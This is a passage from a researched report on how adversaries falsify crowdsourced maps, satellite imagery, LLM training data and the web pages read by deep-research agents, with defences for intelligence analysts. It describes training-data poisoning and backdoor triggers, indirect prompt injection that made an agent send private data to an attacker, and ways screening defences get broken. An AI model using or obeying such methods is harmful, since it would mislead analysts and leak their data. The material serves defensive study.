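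The main evidence for Weckert's artwork is his own video, which shows that the trick could work, but not how often it failed or how many phones it needed.

Computer scientists call this kind of deception a Sybil attack, in which one person controls many identities that a system counts as separate contributors. The attack doesn't require real phones. *Exploiting Social Navigation* (2014) had already shown that a Sybil attack on Waze needed few resources.

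The most thorough test is in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2015). The researchers worked on nearly empty roads in the small hours and stopped if a real Waze user came near. In a follow-up test on 18 roads across five US states and British Columbia, one slow false vehicle was enough to make Waze show congestion on every road. In another test, 1,000 false vehicles run from one computer kept a false jam on Waze's map of a Texas highway for an hour.

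When the researchers mixed slow and fast vehicles, the speed that Waze displayed was closer to that of the larger group. The vehicles standing in for honest drivers were also fake, so the test doesn't show how hard it would be to outnumber real drivers at rush hour. Waze and Google have also had a decade to improve their checks. Researchers have continued to study such attacks on navigation apps, including in *On the Impact of Sybil-based Attacks on Mobile Crowdsensing for Transportation* (Söderhäll, Alimadadi and Papadimitratos, 2025).

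A Sybil attack takes the fewest false vehicles where there are few honest users. If a service used the median speed, an attacker would need more than 200 false vehicles to control the result on a road with 200 real ones, but only one on an empty road. Roads near a military base are often almost empty at 3 a.m., and an analyst looking for another Belgorod would be watching those roads.

Checking a second app may not expose a false report. False reports of accidents and roadworks on Waze also appeared on Google Maps about two minutes later, although the false jams did not. An analyst who compared the two apps would have found matching reports of an accident or roadworks, even though both apps were showing the same false report.

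### The edit to the map of Myrnohrad

When a few trusted experts draw a map, one person can falsify it without faking reports from many people. In November 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's map of Ukraine briefly showed that Russia had taken an intersection in the town of Myrnohrad. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that there was no sign of such an advance. Users of Polymarket, a betting site, had bet $1.3 million on whether Russia would capture the town by 15 November. Some stood to make a profit of up to $330 for every dollar they bet.

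The primary account, the Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), says that someone made an unauthorised edit on the night of 15–16 November, US Eastern time, and that it was gone before normal work began on the 16th. The statement doesn't mention betting. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* gives an earlier time, shortly before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, early morning in Washington. The published accounts do not explain the discrepancy.

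On 18 November ISW removed a researcher's name from its maps and website. An unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that ISW had fired the person, but ISW did not confirm this. No published evidence shows that the researcher placed a bet or shared in the winnings, so fraud is only suspected. There was a financial motive for it. Meduza's *Ukrainian war tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket* (2025) counts nearly 100 active bets on the war that month, with almost $100 million at stake. ISW said it strongly objected to anyone using its maps to settle bets.

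Under the rules of Polymarket's *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 15*, the intersection counted as captured if ISW shaded any part of it red by the deadline, even if Russia later lost control of it. An analysis pipeline that copied the map at the wrong moment could make the same mistake, keeping the false advance after ISW had removed it.

ISW now adds a note to the map while its staff are editing and replaces it when the day's changes are final. The note helps human readers, but a program that copies only the coloured areas would miss it.

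### The false forest on Yandex Maps

The Russian technology company Yandex hid a military site on its map. On 17 August 2026 the Finnish broadcaster Yle reported that copied patches of forest covered a missile position near Kronstadt, a naval base off St Petersburg. According to The Insider's *Russian tech giant Yandex puts fake forest over satellite image*, the position had held Bastion anti-ship missiles and radars. Seams in the image and repeated vegetation exposed the edit.

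The Insider reports that the site is still visible on Western maps. Meduza's *Yandex digitally added forest to maps to hide Russian military sites* (2026) adds that the missile batteries are missing from foreign images taken since April. Both can be true because mobile launchers can leave while the roads and buildings stay. An analyst therefore needs images from similar dates to tell whether someone has hidden equipment or moved it.

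Marko Eklund, a former Finnish military intelligence officer, called the edit militarily useless because Ukraine and Western countries have their own images. He suspected that an administrative order was behind it, but Yandex did not answer Yle's questions. Euromaidan Press' *Russian maps blurred 119 of Russia’s own military sites* reports that Yandex had received a similar order in December 2024, when a Moscow court told it to mask an oil refinery in Ryazan after Ukrainian strikes.

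Yandex usually blurred sensitive sites, which can reveal their location. The Federation of American Scientists' *Widespread Blurring of Satellite Images Reveals Secret Facilities* describes how this revealed the exact outlines of more than 300 sites in Israel and Turkey. A convincing fake forest edited over a base gives no such clue. Software that classifies land would record trees, and software that compares images from different dates might report the base as demolished.

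Purchased images can also be altered. Strick (2026), in *OSINT Field Notes #13*, describes an aerial picture of Volkel Air Base in the Netherlands that the researcher Hans Kristensen bought in 2013. Trees, fields and invented roads had replaced a weapons storage area. Strick warns that an edit made with generative AI could be harder to spot than Yandex's repeated trees.

### Checks on contributors and edits

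Device attestation uses a phone's hardware to confirm that a genuine app is running on a real device. It would make simulating 1,000 vehicles in software much harder, but it would not have exposed Weckert's 99 phones, which were real. It also does not prove where a phone is, because a real phone can receive false satellite navigation signals.

Wang and colleagues proposed detecting false vehicles by checking whether phones had been near each other. Phones in nearby cars would confirm each other's presence by short-range radio, and over months these encounters would form a network. False vehicles could connect to honest drivers only through the attacker's own real phones, so they would form a cluster with few links to everyone else.

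In a simulation with 10,000 honest users and 1,000 false vehicles, the method ranked a false vehicle as more suspicious than an honest user over 98% of the time when the attacker used one real phone. The attacker needed at least 500 real phones to make the method no better than guessing. However, the pattern of meetings came from a mathematical model, and a real city might differ. The service would also have to keep a record of which phones had met, which an intelligence agency might want to steal.

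A service can instead give more weight to contributors with a long, accurate history. As on social media, this also discounts honest newcomers, and the ISW case shows that it offers little protection against a trusted insider. Discarding reports that conflict with one another is also risky, because an attacker could send contradictory reports to make the service discard honest ones.

Comparison with other providers exposed the Yandex forest because the other companies had their own images. This method works less well for a false traffic jam, which may disappear before a satellite passes overhead.

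An edit log records who changed a map and when, so the publisher can reverse a bad change, but the reversal doesn't correct copies that others have already made. In 2018 OpenStreetMap, a volunteer mapping project, reversed an act of vandalism so quickly that nobody noticed it until the map supplier Mapbox distributed the vandalised version to its customers. An analysis pipeline therefore needs to check the original map to see whether the items it copied are still there.

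## Planting content in the web data that language models learn from

Developers train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it copied from the public web. What the model learns stays in its weights, the numbers that determine its output, even if a publisher later corrects or deletes the page. This makes errors harder to correct than those in a copied map. An agency that uses a commercial model to summarise reports is therefore also relying on text that strangers posted years ago.

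### From a web page to a model

Many training collections start with Common Crawl, a free public archive that releases about 2 billion web pages a month. Its crawler finds pages through links and site directories and downloads their raw code. Developers extract the text, filter out spam and other poor material, remove duplicates and train the model on what is left. In post-training, they teach it to answer questions and refuse some requests. Many chatbots also search the web while answering, so a planted page can reach a user even if it was never in the training data.

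Planted text can be lost at each of these steps. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run the scripts that some sites use to load their articles, and it archived only pages without article text from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese PR firms that republish state media under other names. Filters also remove planted text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers excluded domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and filtered Russian-language text by topic because Russian law suppresses dissenting views on some subjects.

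Removing duplicates from training data should reduce the effect of posting the same story on a hundred sites, but the removal is often incomplete. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found 118 million state media articles in FineWeb, a filtered version of Common Crawl. Only 58 million would remain if FineWeb removed duplicates across all its crawls instead of within each one. A page that stays online for years can therefore enter the training data many times.

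An adversary might plant text to make a model repeat a claim or adopt a slant whenever a subject comes up. They might also use it to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The evidence for these two effects comes from different kinds of study.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that look like local news outlets and republish pro-Kremlin material. The French agency Viginum exposed it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst linked the network's infrastructure to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea, and to the company's owner, who has ties to the Russian-backed government there. That evidence concerns who runs the sites and doesn't establish who ordered or paid for them.

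Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that about 40 of the Pravda network's 150 sites were in Russian, and that the network produced nothing original. It copies Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and Telegram channels, and relies heavily on machine translation. According to CheckFirst's *"Pravda" Network*, by early 2025 the network used 140 subdomains aimed at more than 83 countries, some in minority languages. *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, from the news-reliability rating company NewsGuard, says the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, which spread just 207 false claims.

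Few people read these articles, so researchers have looked for another purpose. Alyukov's *Is Russia really 'grooming' Western AI?* (2025) describes one theory that the network exists to impress Western observers with Russia's reach, and another that it exists to feed language models. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, called the second idea "LLM grooming". DFRLab considers that purpose almost certain and points out that the sites' directories make them easy to crawl. But ordinary publishers also make their sites easy to crawl, to appear in search results.

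Wikipedia is another way into training data. In *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, DFRLab and CheckFirst counted 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 pages in 44 languages, almost half of them in Russian. A link doesn't add the linked article's text to the training data, but the editor who added the link may have copied the article's claim into the Wikipedia page.

### DFRLab's audit of Common Crawl

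In April 2026 DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* examined how much of this material Common Crawl had archived. The researchers searched the archive's public index for pages from the network's English-language site and from several other Russian and Chinese operations. They found that the archive contained about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier.

The number of pages has grown sharply but is still small. Even if all 40,000 were in a single monthly release, they would make up one page in 50,000. Li and colleagues found about 200 times as many English pages from Russian state media in FineWeb (8.26 million), although that figure includes repeated copies.

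Brandizzi's *The Digital Poisoners* reports a much larger count of nearly 2 million non-English documents from 2024 in Common Crawl, using a list of 306 domains. This count needs caution because it probably includes legitimate newspapers. About a third of the documents found across all years were in Slovak and another third in Ukrainian, and Slovakia and Ukraine both have legitimate newspapers with "Pravda" in their names. Brandizzi classed only 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda.

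DFRLab then tested whether a model had memorised any of the archived text. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that has had no post-training and continues whatever text it receives. The researchers entered the opening sentence of an article and compared the model's continuation with the original. A long, nearly identical continuation is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. The model also reproduced a press release for a Chinese state television documentary. It did not reproduce articles from Reliable Russian News, part of the Russian operation Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. DFRLab could not run a meaningful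 test for Pravda because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

The Doppelgänger result illustrates why presence in a crawl doesn't prove influence. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or the pages may have appeared too rarely in the training data for the model to memorise them. Even a model that has memorised the RT article well enough to complete it may also have been trained on several rebuttals, and may call the claim false when asked about it.

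DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". Its test supports this for the RT article but not for Pravda. Breaking Defense's opinion piece *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing* does not distinguish between them. It lists Pravda, Glassbridge and RT together, then says that a model reproduced "this content".

### The dispute over "LLM grooming"

The evidence that the network has affected chatbots comes mainly from NewsGuard's audits. In March 2025 NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about false claims from the network. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that 33.5% of answers repeated the claim, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% were inconclusive. NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the chatbots failed to counter Pravda claims 24% of the time, including failures to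 respond. If the inconclusive answers in March were also failures to respond, the comparable March figure would be about 52%.

NewsGuard's later figures cover false claims in the news generally, so they don't measure Pravda's influence, though people sometimes quote them as if they did. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the rate at which chatbots repeated false claims rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of just over 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026.

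Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller effect. In April 2025, they gave each of 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, collecting 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, mostly while disputing the claim or calling it unverified.

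Five of the prompts came from NewsGuard, five matched obscure details in Pravda stories, and three concerned broad claims that reputable outlets had already debunked. NewsGuard's prompts produced 14 of the 34 answers that cited Pravda, the prompts on obscure details produced the other 20, and those on broad claims produced none. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have affected all three groups. They attribute the citations to data voids, which are subjects on which good sources have published little or nothing.

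Audits disagree in large part because they test different subjects. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately chose subjects with little mainstream coverage and found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false Kremlin-aligned claims in about 70% of answers. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 15 false stories that had spread widely and had already been fact-checked by NewsGuard, and found that six chatbots debunked them about three-quarters of the time.

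The measured failure rate also depends on how the questions are worded. NewsGuard uses neutral questions, leading questions that assume the claim is true, and requests from a pretend propagandist who wants help spreading it. NewsGuard defends this mix on the grounds that real users do all three. But suppose a chatbot gets equal numbers of each and fails on 10% of neutral questions, 30% of leading ones and 60% of the propagandist's requests. Its overall failure rate is 33%, while an analyst who asks neutral questions would see 10%. The propagandist's requests mainly test whether a chatbot will help to deceive someone else. NPR used only neutral and leading questions.

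The reported failure rate depends on how answers are scored. The British think tank Demos studied 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a sanctioned Russian organisation. InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) reports that about one in six answers supported the claims, another 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them. The failure rate is about 17% if only answers supporting the claims count as failures, and about 48% if those that used the claims without mentioning their origin also count. Alyukov and colleagues used a narrow definition of failure.

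Models also differ widely in how often they repeat false claims. In NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, Claude did so 10% of the time and Perplexity almost half the time, according to The Decoder. NewsGuard tests claims in the month they spread. Later tests can produce lower rates because the models may find fact-checks published since then.

The data-void explanation is convincing for obscure claims, but it doesn't rule out manipulation, because a propagandist can fill a gap on purpose. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) studies this attack. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge the possibility, but think Pravda copies too indiscriminately to be targeting gaps.

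Both sides also have trouble showing what a chatbot learned in training, because one with web access may have found a false claim seconds before repeating it. The largest recent audit, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), points to search. It examined 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Pravda accounted for only 1% of those citations, and openly Russian state media and institutions for most of the rest. Such citations were most common on well-documented subjects, so data voids can't fully explain them. The answers were still generally factual.

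### State media in training data

There is better evidence that ordinary state media affects models through training. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a 2026 study in *Nature* by Waight, Yang and colleagues, found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in an open training collection matched state-coordinated media. The share was as high as 24% among documents mentioning political leaders or institutions.

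The researchers then trained an open model, Llama-2-13b, on more of this material. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to Chinese prompts were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. This is direct evidence that the material can change a model's answers, but the model received it in concentrated form after its main training. The evidence on commercial models is indirect. Human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons, but this result could also reflect other differences between Chinese and English text.

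Planted or slanted text probably matters most in languages with little else online. Li and colleagues found that state media made up 0.19% of English pages in their 2025 data but 17.8% of Uyghur pages. Even in English, government-controlled outlets' share of state media pages had risen from 39% to 93% since 2013, with the recent part of the rise due to independent broadcasters blocking crawlers.

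### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the study people cite most often on the danger of planted text, tested a backdoor. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and mixed in documents that taught each model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

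They found that 250 documents were enough at every model size, while 100 were not. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the attack required no more planted documents. The 250 documents made up about 420,000 of that model's 260 billion training tokens (words or parts of words), or 0.00016%. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would have made large models much harder to attack.

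The result doesn't show that 250 articles can change a model's output about a war. Nobody else uses the trigger phrase, so the model learns the same behaviour from every document that contains it, and adding clean text provides no conflicting examples. But if the training data contained a million documents about a war, 250 planted ones would make up 0.025% of them and would compete with all the others.

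If only 20 genuine documents mentioned an obscure village, 250 planted ones would make up 93% of the training documents about it. That might be enough to teach the model a false claim about the village, but Souly and colleagues did not test this. The planted documents would also have to get through filtering and the removal of duplicates.

The researchers did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training, and they say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. DFRLab's statement that only a full retrain can remove harmful content is therefore too strong, at least for backdoors.

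### What an intelligence agency can check

An agency can ask a vendor when its training data ends, which crawls it used and which domains it removed. The agency usually can't verify the answers unless the vendor gives it access to the data. The Breaking Defense article calls for records of the training data for any model used in defence, and says it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered poisoned data in its systems.

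The agency can test the model directly by asking the same neutral question in several languages, with web search off and then on. A false claim that appears only with search on probably came from a retrieved page. One that appears with search off came from training, or the model made it up. The agency may also know the truth about obscure events that no fact-checker has covered, which lets it test the subjects where public audits are weakest. It should run these tests on a copy of the model that the vendor can't observe, because the questions would reveal what the agency knows. It also has to repeat the tests after every update.

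Memorised text is harder to find in commercial models. DFRLab says its method doesn't work on conversational models, although Waight and colleagues got commercial models to complete 3–10% of distinctive state media phrases. A completed phrase would show that the model was probably trained on the text, but not that it would present the text's claims as true.

Ordinary testing can't practically rule out a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears and the testers don't know what the trigger is. If a pipeline reads public posts, an adversary could activate the backdoor by posting the trigger. An analyst would easily spot gibberish in the model's output, but a backdoor that made the model leave out one unit's movements would be hard to notice.

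An agency can limit the damage from false claims without knowing what data a model was trained on. It can require every statement in a summary to cite a collected document, and treat any statement without a citation as unsupported. This would catch a false claim that came only from the model's training, but not bias in the selection of documents the summary mentions.

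## Misleading documents in language-model research tools

Requiring every statement to cite a collected document helps only if the document is true. This matters most for deep-research agents, language-model systems that run many searches, read the results and write a cited report. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer them to the public.

### How the agent works

Suppose an analyst asks whether a country is about to move armour towards its border. The agent plans its research by splitting the question into smaller ones, perhaps about rail traffic, fuel deliveries and reservists, and writes search queries for each. A search engine returns results, each with a title, an address and a snippet (a summary of about 25 words). The agent opens some of the pages, but sites such as Reddit block simple automated visitors, leaving it with only the snippet. It saves what seems relevant as notes and uses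 them to decide what to search for next. After several rounds, it writes the report from its notes and adds citations.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, review 34 security studies of these agents and related search tools. They point out that an agent chooses its next searches based on what it has already read. A false page that it reads early can therefore change what it looks for as well as what it reports. The agent's notes also lose detail, much as fact extraction does in an analysis pipeline. The finished report can cite the false page accurately alongside dozens of sound citations.

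### Believing a document and obeying one

A misleading document can make an agent fail in two ways. In retrieval poisoning, someone places misleading text where the agent will find it and use it as evidence. For example, a web page might falsely claim that a tank brigade has left its base. In indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. For example, invisible text on the page might tell AI tools to leave the brigade out of their reports.

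Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, compared both methods on 13 models. They asked the models for recommendations in health, finance, law and consumer technology, and counted an attack as successful if the model recommended the attacker's choice. Hidden instructions succeeded in 0.3% of cases on average, and invented facts hidden in the same part of the page succeeded in 2.4%. Visible false evidence succeeded much more often. One page from a fake institution succeeded in 14.2% of cases, three sources that seemed to agree independently in 24.8%, and three that cited one another in 37.2%.

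A likely reason is that developers train models to refuse instructions found in documents, and a false fact contains no instruction to refuse. But prompt injection, unlike a false fact, can make a tool leak private data. Luo and colleagues describe an experiment in which hidden instructions on a website made an agent look up private company data and send it to the attacker. An intelligence tool that could read both the open web and internal files would face the same risk.

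### One sentence on a popular page

To poison an agent's evidence, an adversary has to get the false text in front of it. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, showed in May 2026 that this can be easier than it sounds. The researchers, from Cornell Tech, gave three open-source agents 176 questions in 11 topics, such as antivirus software, local restaurants and how to cancel an internet contract. Between 17% and 23% of the pages that the agents retrieved came from sites where users write the content, mostly Reddit. The same pages also kept coming back, which the researchers measured as recurrence:

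recurrence of a page = number of questions for which the agent retrieved it / number of questions on the topic

If a topic has 16 questions and the agent retrieves one forum thread for 12 of them, the thread's recurrence is 0.75. The agent OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a set about comparing products, a recurrence of 1. Recurrence shows how many reports a page could reach, but not whether the agent will use the page's content.

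An agent that runs many searches may still find few sources, because differently worded queries on one subject tend to return the same popular pages. More searches also give a false page more chances to appear. If a page turns up in 10% of searches, an agent that makes 20 independent searches has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding it. A second agent is a poor check on the first if it uses the same search engine. Of the 54 user-written pages that recurred within a topic for the agent Co-STORM, 37 also recurred for another agent, STORM.

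The researchers then intercepted the search results on their way to each agent and added about 13 words to the snippet of one frequently retrieved page per topic, without changing anything on the real web. The added text promoted something invented, such as a restaurant that doesn't exist.

| Agent | Altered snippet reached the agent (all runs) | Report cited the altered page (all runs) | Report named the invented item (all runs) | Report named the invented item (only runs that the snippet reached) |
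|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The study's best-known figure, 38–51%, comes from the last column. The abstract describes it as the share of reports that cited the planted text, and Luo and colleagues repeat that description. The detailed results show that it is the share that named the invented item, counting only runs in which the altered snippet reached the agent. Across all runs, 34–61% of reports cited the altered page and 22–37% named the item. The columns are consistent with each other. For Co-STORM, 60.6% × 50.6% gives 30.7%.

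Genuine text around the planted passage gave only modest protection. When the agents received whole Reddit threads, up to three of which ended with a longer planted passage, the planted text made up at most 4% of what they retrieved. Reports still named the invented item in 30–53% of the runs in which the passage reached the agents.

The subject of the question made a large difference. No altered snippet reached any agent on questions about weight-loss supplements, probably because health authorities and other official sources dominated the results. An invented cryptocurrency got into at most 30% of the reports it could have reached, while an invented roadside assistance service got into 45–100%.

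All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so attacks may succeed less often against current tools. Chen and colleagues found that the success rate across all their attacks ranged from 0.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% against Gemini 3 Flash. Commercial agents also differ in how often they cite user-written pages, which made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations and 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's (3 of 748) on the same 176 questions.

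Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. After a draft of the Cornell study appeared, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements reported that people were already planting material there to influence AI answers. Zhang and colleagues then simulated such an attack with 460 questions about supplements, and the agent recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports. The moderators' account does not show how often real attempts succeed.

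### False reports that look authoritative

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* by Zhu, Li and colleagues (July 2026) focuses on what happens once an agent can access a false document. For each of 100 research tasks, the study's system, MisKnow-Agent, generated a specific false conclusion. One was that a chemistry program had a new feature, with made-up accuracy figures. The system then wrote supporting documents in the style of scientific papers, news stories, blogs and social media posts, and attributed them to invented institutions. After checking, 5,933 documents remained.

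The researchers placed the documents where the agents' search tools could return them. They tested two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models. They counted a report as a failure only if it presented the false conclusion as its own finding, not if it only quoted or refuted the conclusion.

No report adopted the false conclusion without a planted document, but an average of 54.7% did with one. An agent would be unlikely to invent the same nonexistent feature by chance, so the zero is unsurprising, but it shows that the planted documents caused the failures. The 54.7% mainly measures how often agents believed the planted documents, because in the researchers' standard setup, with up to three planted documents, the search tools returned at least one of them for 72–98% of tasks. A real adversary's documents would have to compete with the rest of the web to appear in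 the search results.

The researchers then varied one condition at a time:

| Condition | Average share of reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Apparent authority of the source | high 61.0%, medium 57.7%, low 46.2% |
| Style | scientific paper 61.0%, blog 53.0%, news story 44.0%, social media post 37.5% |
| Time of first appearance | first search 40.5%, during research 44.2%, just before writing 85.5% |
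| Place in the search results | top 66.2%, spread out 65.5%, bottom 64.5% |
| Number of documents | one 54.7%, two 59.5%, three 61.0%, four 60.3%, five 58.3% |

Timing had the largest effect. Later searches can contradict or crowd out a false document that arrives early, but not one that arrives just before the agent starts writing. An outsider would find it hard to control that timing but much easier to control the document's style. On style, a paper-like format mattered more than the apparent standing of the institution.

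Extra documents added little in these tests, but Chen and colleagues found that they can matter. With Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate of their apparently independent sources rose from 39% with one source to 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a single source had almost no effect. When Zhu and colleagues tested Gemini Deep Research, its adoption of false conclusions also rose, from 27% with one document to 54% with three. The disagreement may therefore come partly from differences between models. Zhu and colleagues had to supply the documents through Gemini's interface for a user's own files, so they did not test planting pages on the web. Gemini Deep Research adopted only 8% of the false conclusions from low-authority sources, a much lower share than the open-source agents did.

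The most troubling result is that research agents adopted false conclusions from documents that their own underlying models could recognise as misleading. Before the experiment, five models with web search checked every document, and the researchers kept only those that all five classed as misleading. Three of these models then powered the agents. They recognised the falsehood when checking it was their whole task, but often missed it during a long piece of research. They wouldn't necessarily recognise every false document if asked, because the researchers had revised or removed those that any of the five models failed to catch.

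### Attacks on the plan and attacks that adapt

An adversary can also influence which questions the agent asks. Luo and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with invented consumer products and a small, closed collection of web pages. The planted pages introduced a made-up measure of quality on which the adversary's product did well. The agent always chose the best product without an attack, but with these pages present it chose the adversary's product in 16% of reports when the collection had many genuine pages on the subject and in 28% when it had few.

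Pages that only praised the product succeeded in 0% and 6% of reports, and pages that also included instructions for AI tools succeeded in 5% and 1%. Genuine reviews contradicted the praise but not the invented measure, which none of them mentioned. At least 96% of the reports included the measure. The intelligence equivalent might be an invented sign that a military unit is ready to fight. An agent that adopted this sign could reach the wrong conclusion even if every other fact in its notes was true. Nobody has published a test of this scenario.

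Most experiments also use a fixed set of attacks, which makes defences look better than they would against an attacker who learns from failure. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, had an attacking program revise its methods over three rounds and gave the defending model descriptions of the methods used so far. After each of these updates, the attacks still disrupted 60–65% of answers on average. Two fixed attacks disrupted 18% and 38% of answers against defences updated in the same way.

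In the final round, after the last update, the models refused to answer in about 48% of cases because they couldn't reconcile the false evidence with the genuine documents, and they adopted the false evidence in about 17%. In Daniel and Herbig's terms, the attacks created doubt more often than confidence in a wrong answer. An analyst would probably rather have no answer than a false one, but an adversary who only wants to cause delay may be satisfied with either. The questions were short and factual and required combining several documents, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether the results carry over to full deep research.

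### What each defence gains and costs

Blocking user-written sources stops the attack in the Cornell study because the planted text never reaches the agent. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight such sites, Co-STORM used 10.2 sources per question instead of 12.5 and didn't search for replacements. An automatic quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but the researchers warn that it mostly reflects how well the model writes. An intelligence tool would lose more, because it would no longer collect the eyewitness posts that make social media worth monitoring. The tool would also remain vulnerable to false scientific papers, which were the most persuasive documents in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

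**Verification prompts** instruct the agent to treat a claim as unconfirmed until a primary source or several independent ones support it. In Zhu and colleagues' tests of DeerFlow, such a prompt lowered adoption from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues measured reductions of 7 to 11 percentage points in three models.

Luo and colleagues' prompt cut the success rate of the attack on planning from 20.0% to 8.8%. But it also reduced how often the agent chose the best product, from 100% to 86.2% of runs without an attack and from 73.1% to 66.2% of runs with one. The prompt worked largely by making the agent decline to choose, so the attack success rate alone overstates its benefit.

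**A second checking agent** takes the finished report, searches for evidence on each important claim, and corrects or removes what it can't support. This lowered adoption in DeerFlow to 20–58%. Adding the verification prompt lowered the best result to 15%, but with one model, Intern-S1-Pro, the combination gave 62%, worse than either defence alone. The checker searched the same contaminated collection, so it could find the same false documents. Checking also adds a round of searches for every important claim.

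The checker in that experiment used the same model as the original agent, which may be another weakness. Chen and colleagues had models rate the credibility of their own answers about consumer technology on a scale from 0 to 1. After successful attacks, the models rated their answers 0.61 on average, while an outside model rated the same answers 0.30. A better checker would use a different model and, above all, sources that the adversary can't edit.

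**Separating data from instructions** means marking retrieved text as material to read, or training the model to follow instructions only from its user. This defends against prompt injection but not against a false document that contains no instructions. Luo and colleagues tested a related method, in which a second model screened each page for attempts to command an AI. It reduced the success rate of pages with instructions from 3.1% to zero without removing any genuine pages, though 3.1% was only five runs out of 160. It had no effect on the attack on planning, and it raised processing costs by about 69%. Other researchers have repeatedly broken defences of this kind with attacks designed to defeat them. An agency still needs the separation to protect its files, but it shouldn't assume a page is true because it passed the screening.

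Filters that look for odd text have a similar weakness. In Zhang and colleagues' test, snippets with planted text read more smoothly than genuine ones, so a filter that discarded clumsy writing would have removed real people's posts and kept the false ones.

The choice of model made a bigger difference than any of these prompts or filters, but a model that resists false recommendations can also reject real software. Claude Sonnet 4.6 endorsed none of the false recommendations in Chen and colleagues' main test, and GPT-5.4-mini endorsed 0.8%. In a further test, the researchers asked both models about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI agent program. With nothing planted, Claude rejected the program or its add-ons as fabricated or unsafe in eight of ten cases. With false pages planted, GPT-5.4-mini recommended an invented add-on in all ten. The models thus made opposite errors despite their similar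 results in the main test. An agency therefore has to test a model on the kind of question it plans to ask, with and without planted documents.

### Tests on intelligence tasks

All these experiments used civilian questions. Publishing false pages would have misled real people, so the researchers instead inserted text into search results or document collections that they controlled. As a result, none of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed tested a poisoning attack on a commercial deep-research product from the open web through to the finished report.

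There is even less published testing on intelligence work. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, reviewed 74 studies and found that researchers had evaluated agents only when nobody was trying to deceive them. The review covers research on poisoning databases of cyber threats, but none of the researchers who presented an OSINT system tested it against the equivalent attack. There was also no shared benchmark for comparing such tools. Armed forces may have run classified tests, but their results aren't public.

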